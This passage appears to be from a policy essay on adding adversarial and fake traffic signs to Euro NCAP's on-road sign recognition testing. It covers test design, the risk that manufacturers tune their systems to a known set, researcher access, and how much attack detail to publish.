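The existing European sign test would be a natural place to start testing adversarial signs, because the technical service already places signs that are missing from the map and records what the car displays. It could add a few altered and false signs, with ordinary signs for comparison. Euro NCAP's *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026) specifies one camera for the road and another for the dashboard, both recording at 20 to 30 frames per second and timestamping each frame. A laboratory could use these cameras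 to measure how far the car was from a sign when its display changed.

Ten test signs with ten runs each would take about five hours of driving at the three minutes per run that Wang and colleagues needed, compared with the five days that What Car? reports for Euro NCAP's road test. Preparing good test signs would take more work. Because attacks transfer so unreliably from one system to another, a small fixed set could make a vulnerable car look safe. Manufacturers could also train their networks on the set once they knew it. Euro NCAP deals with a similar problem by choosing the countries for each route at random, so that manufacturers cannot prepare for just one or two of them. A laboratory could likewise draw its signs from a large collection and replace part of it every year.

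Plain pictures of signs, like those the Ben-Gurion researchers projected, would avoid much of this difficulty. A manufacturer that trained its system to reject them would be solving the actual problem. The test would also need to include real temporary signs, because otherwise a car could pass by rejecting every sign that was not on its map.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to giving researchers access, since a manufacturer can reasonably argue that its detection thresholds are valuable to competitors and attackers. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a partial model, because it lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms. The type-approval rules have no comparable procedure. A less intrusive arrangement would let researchers submit signs to a laboratory, which would test them on a camera that also outputs its confidence in each frame. This would give researchers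 far better evidence than a dashboard icon does, without requiring the manufacturer to hand over its code.

Such a service could also show an attacker posing as a researcher which patterns work on which car. Vetting would reduce that risk, and the laboratory could delay publication until the manufacturer had time to respond. Withholding the patterns permanently would be harder to justify, because it would keep few methods from attackers and would prevent other laboratories from checking the results. Irshad and colleagues have released the code for their worn signs, and McAfee needed only a strip of tape. Publishing how often each type of attack succeeds against each car would reveal much less to an attacker than publishing the patterns, and would still let buyers compare cars.
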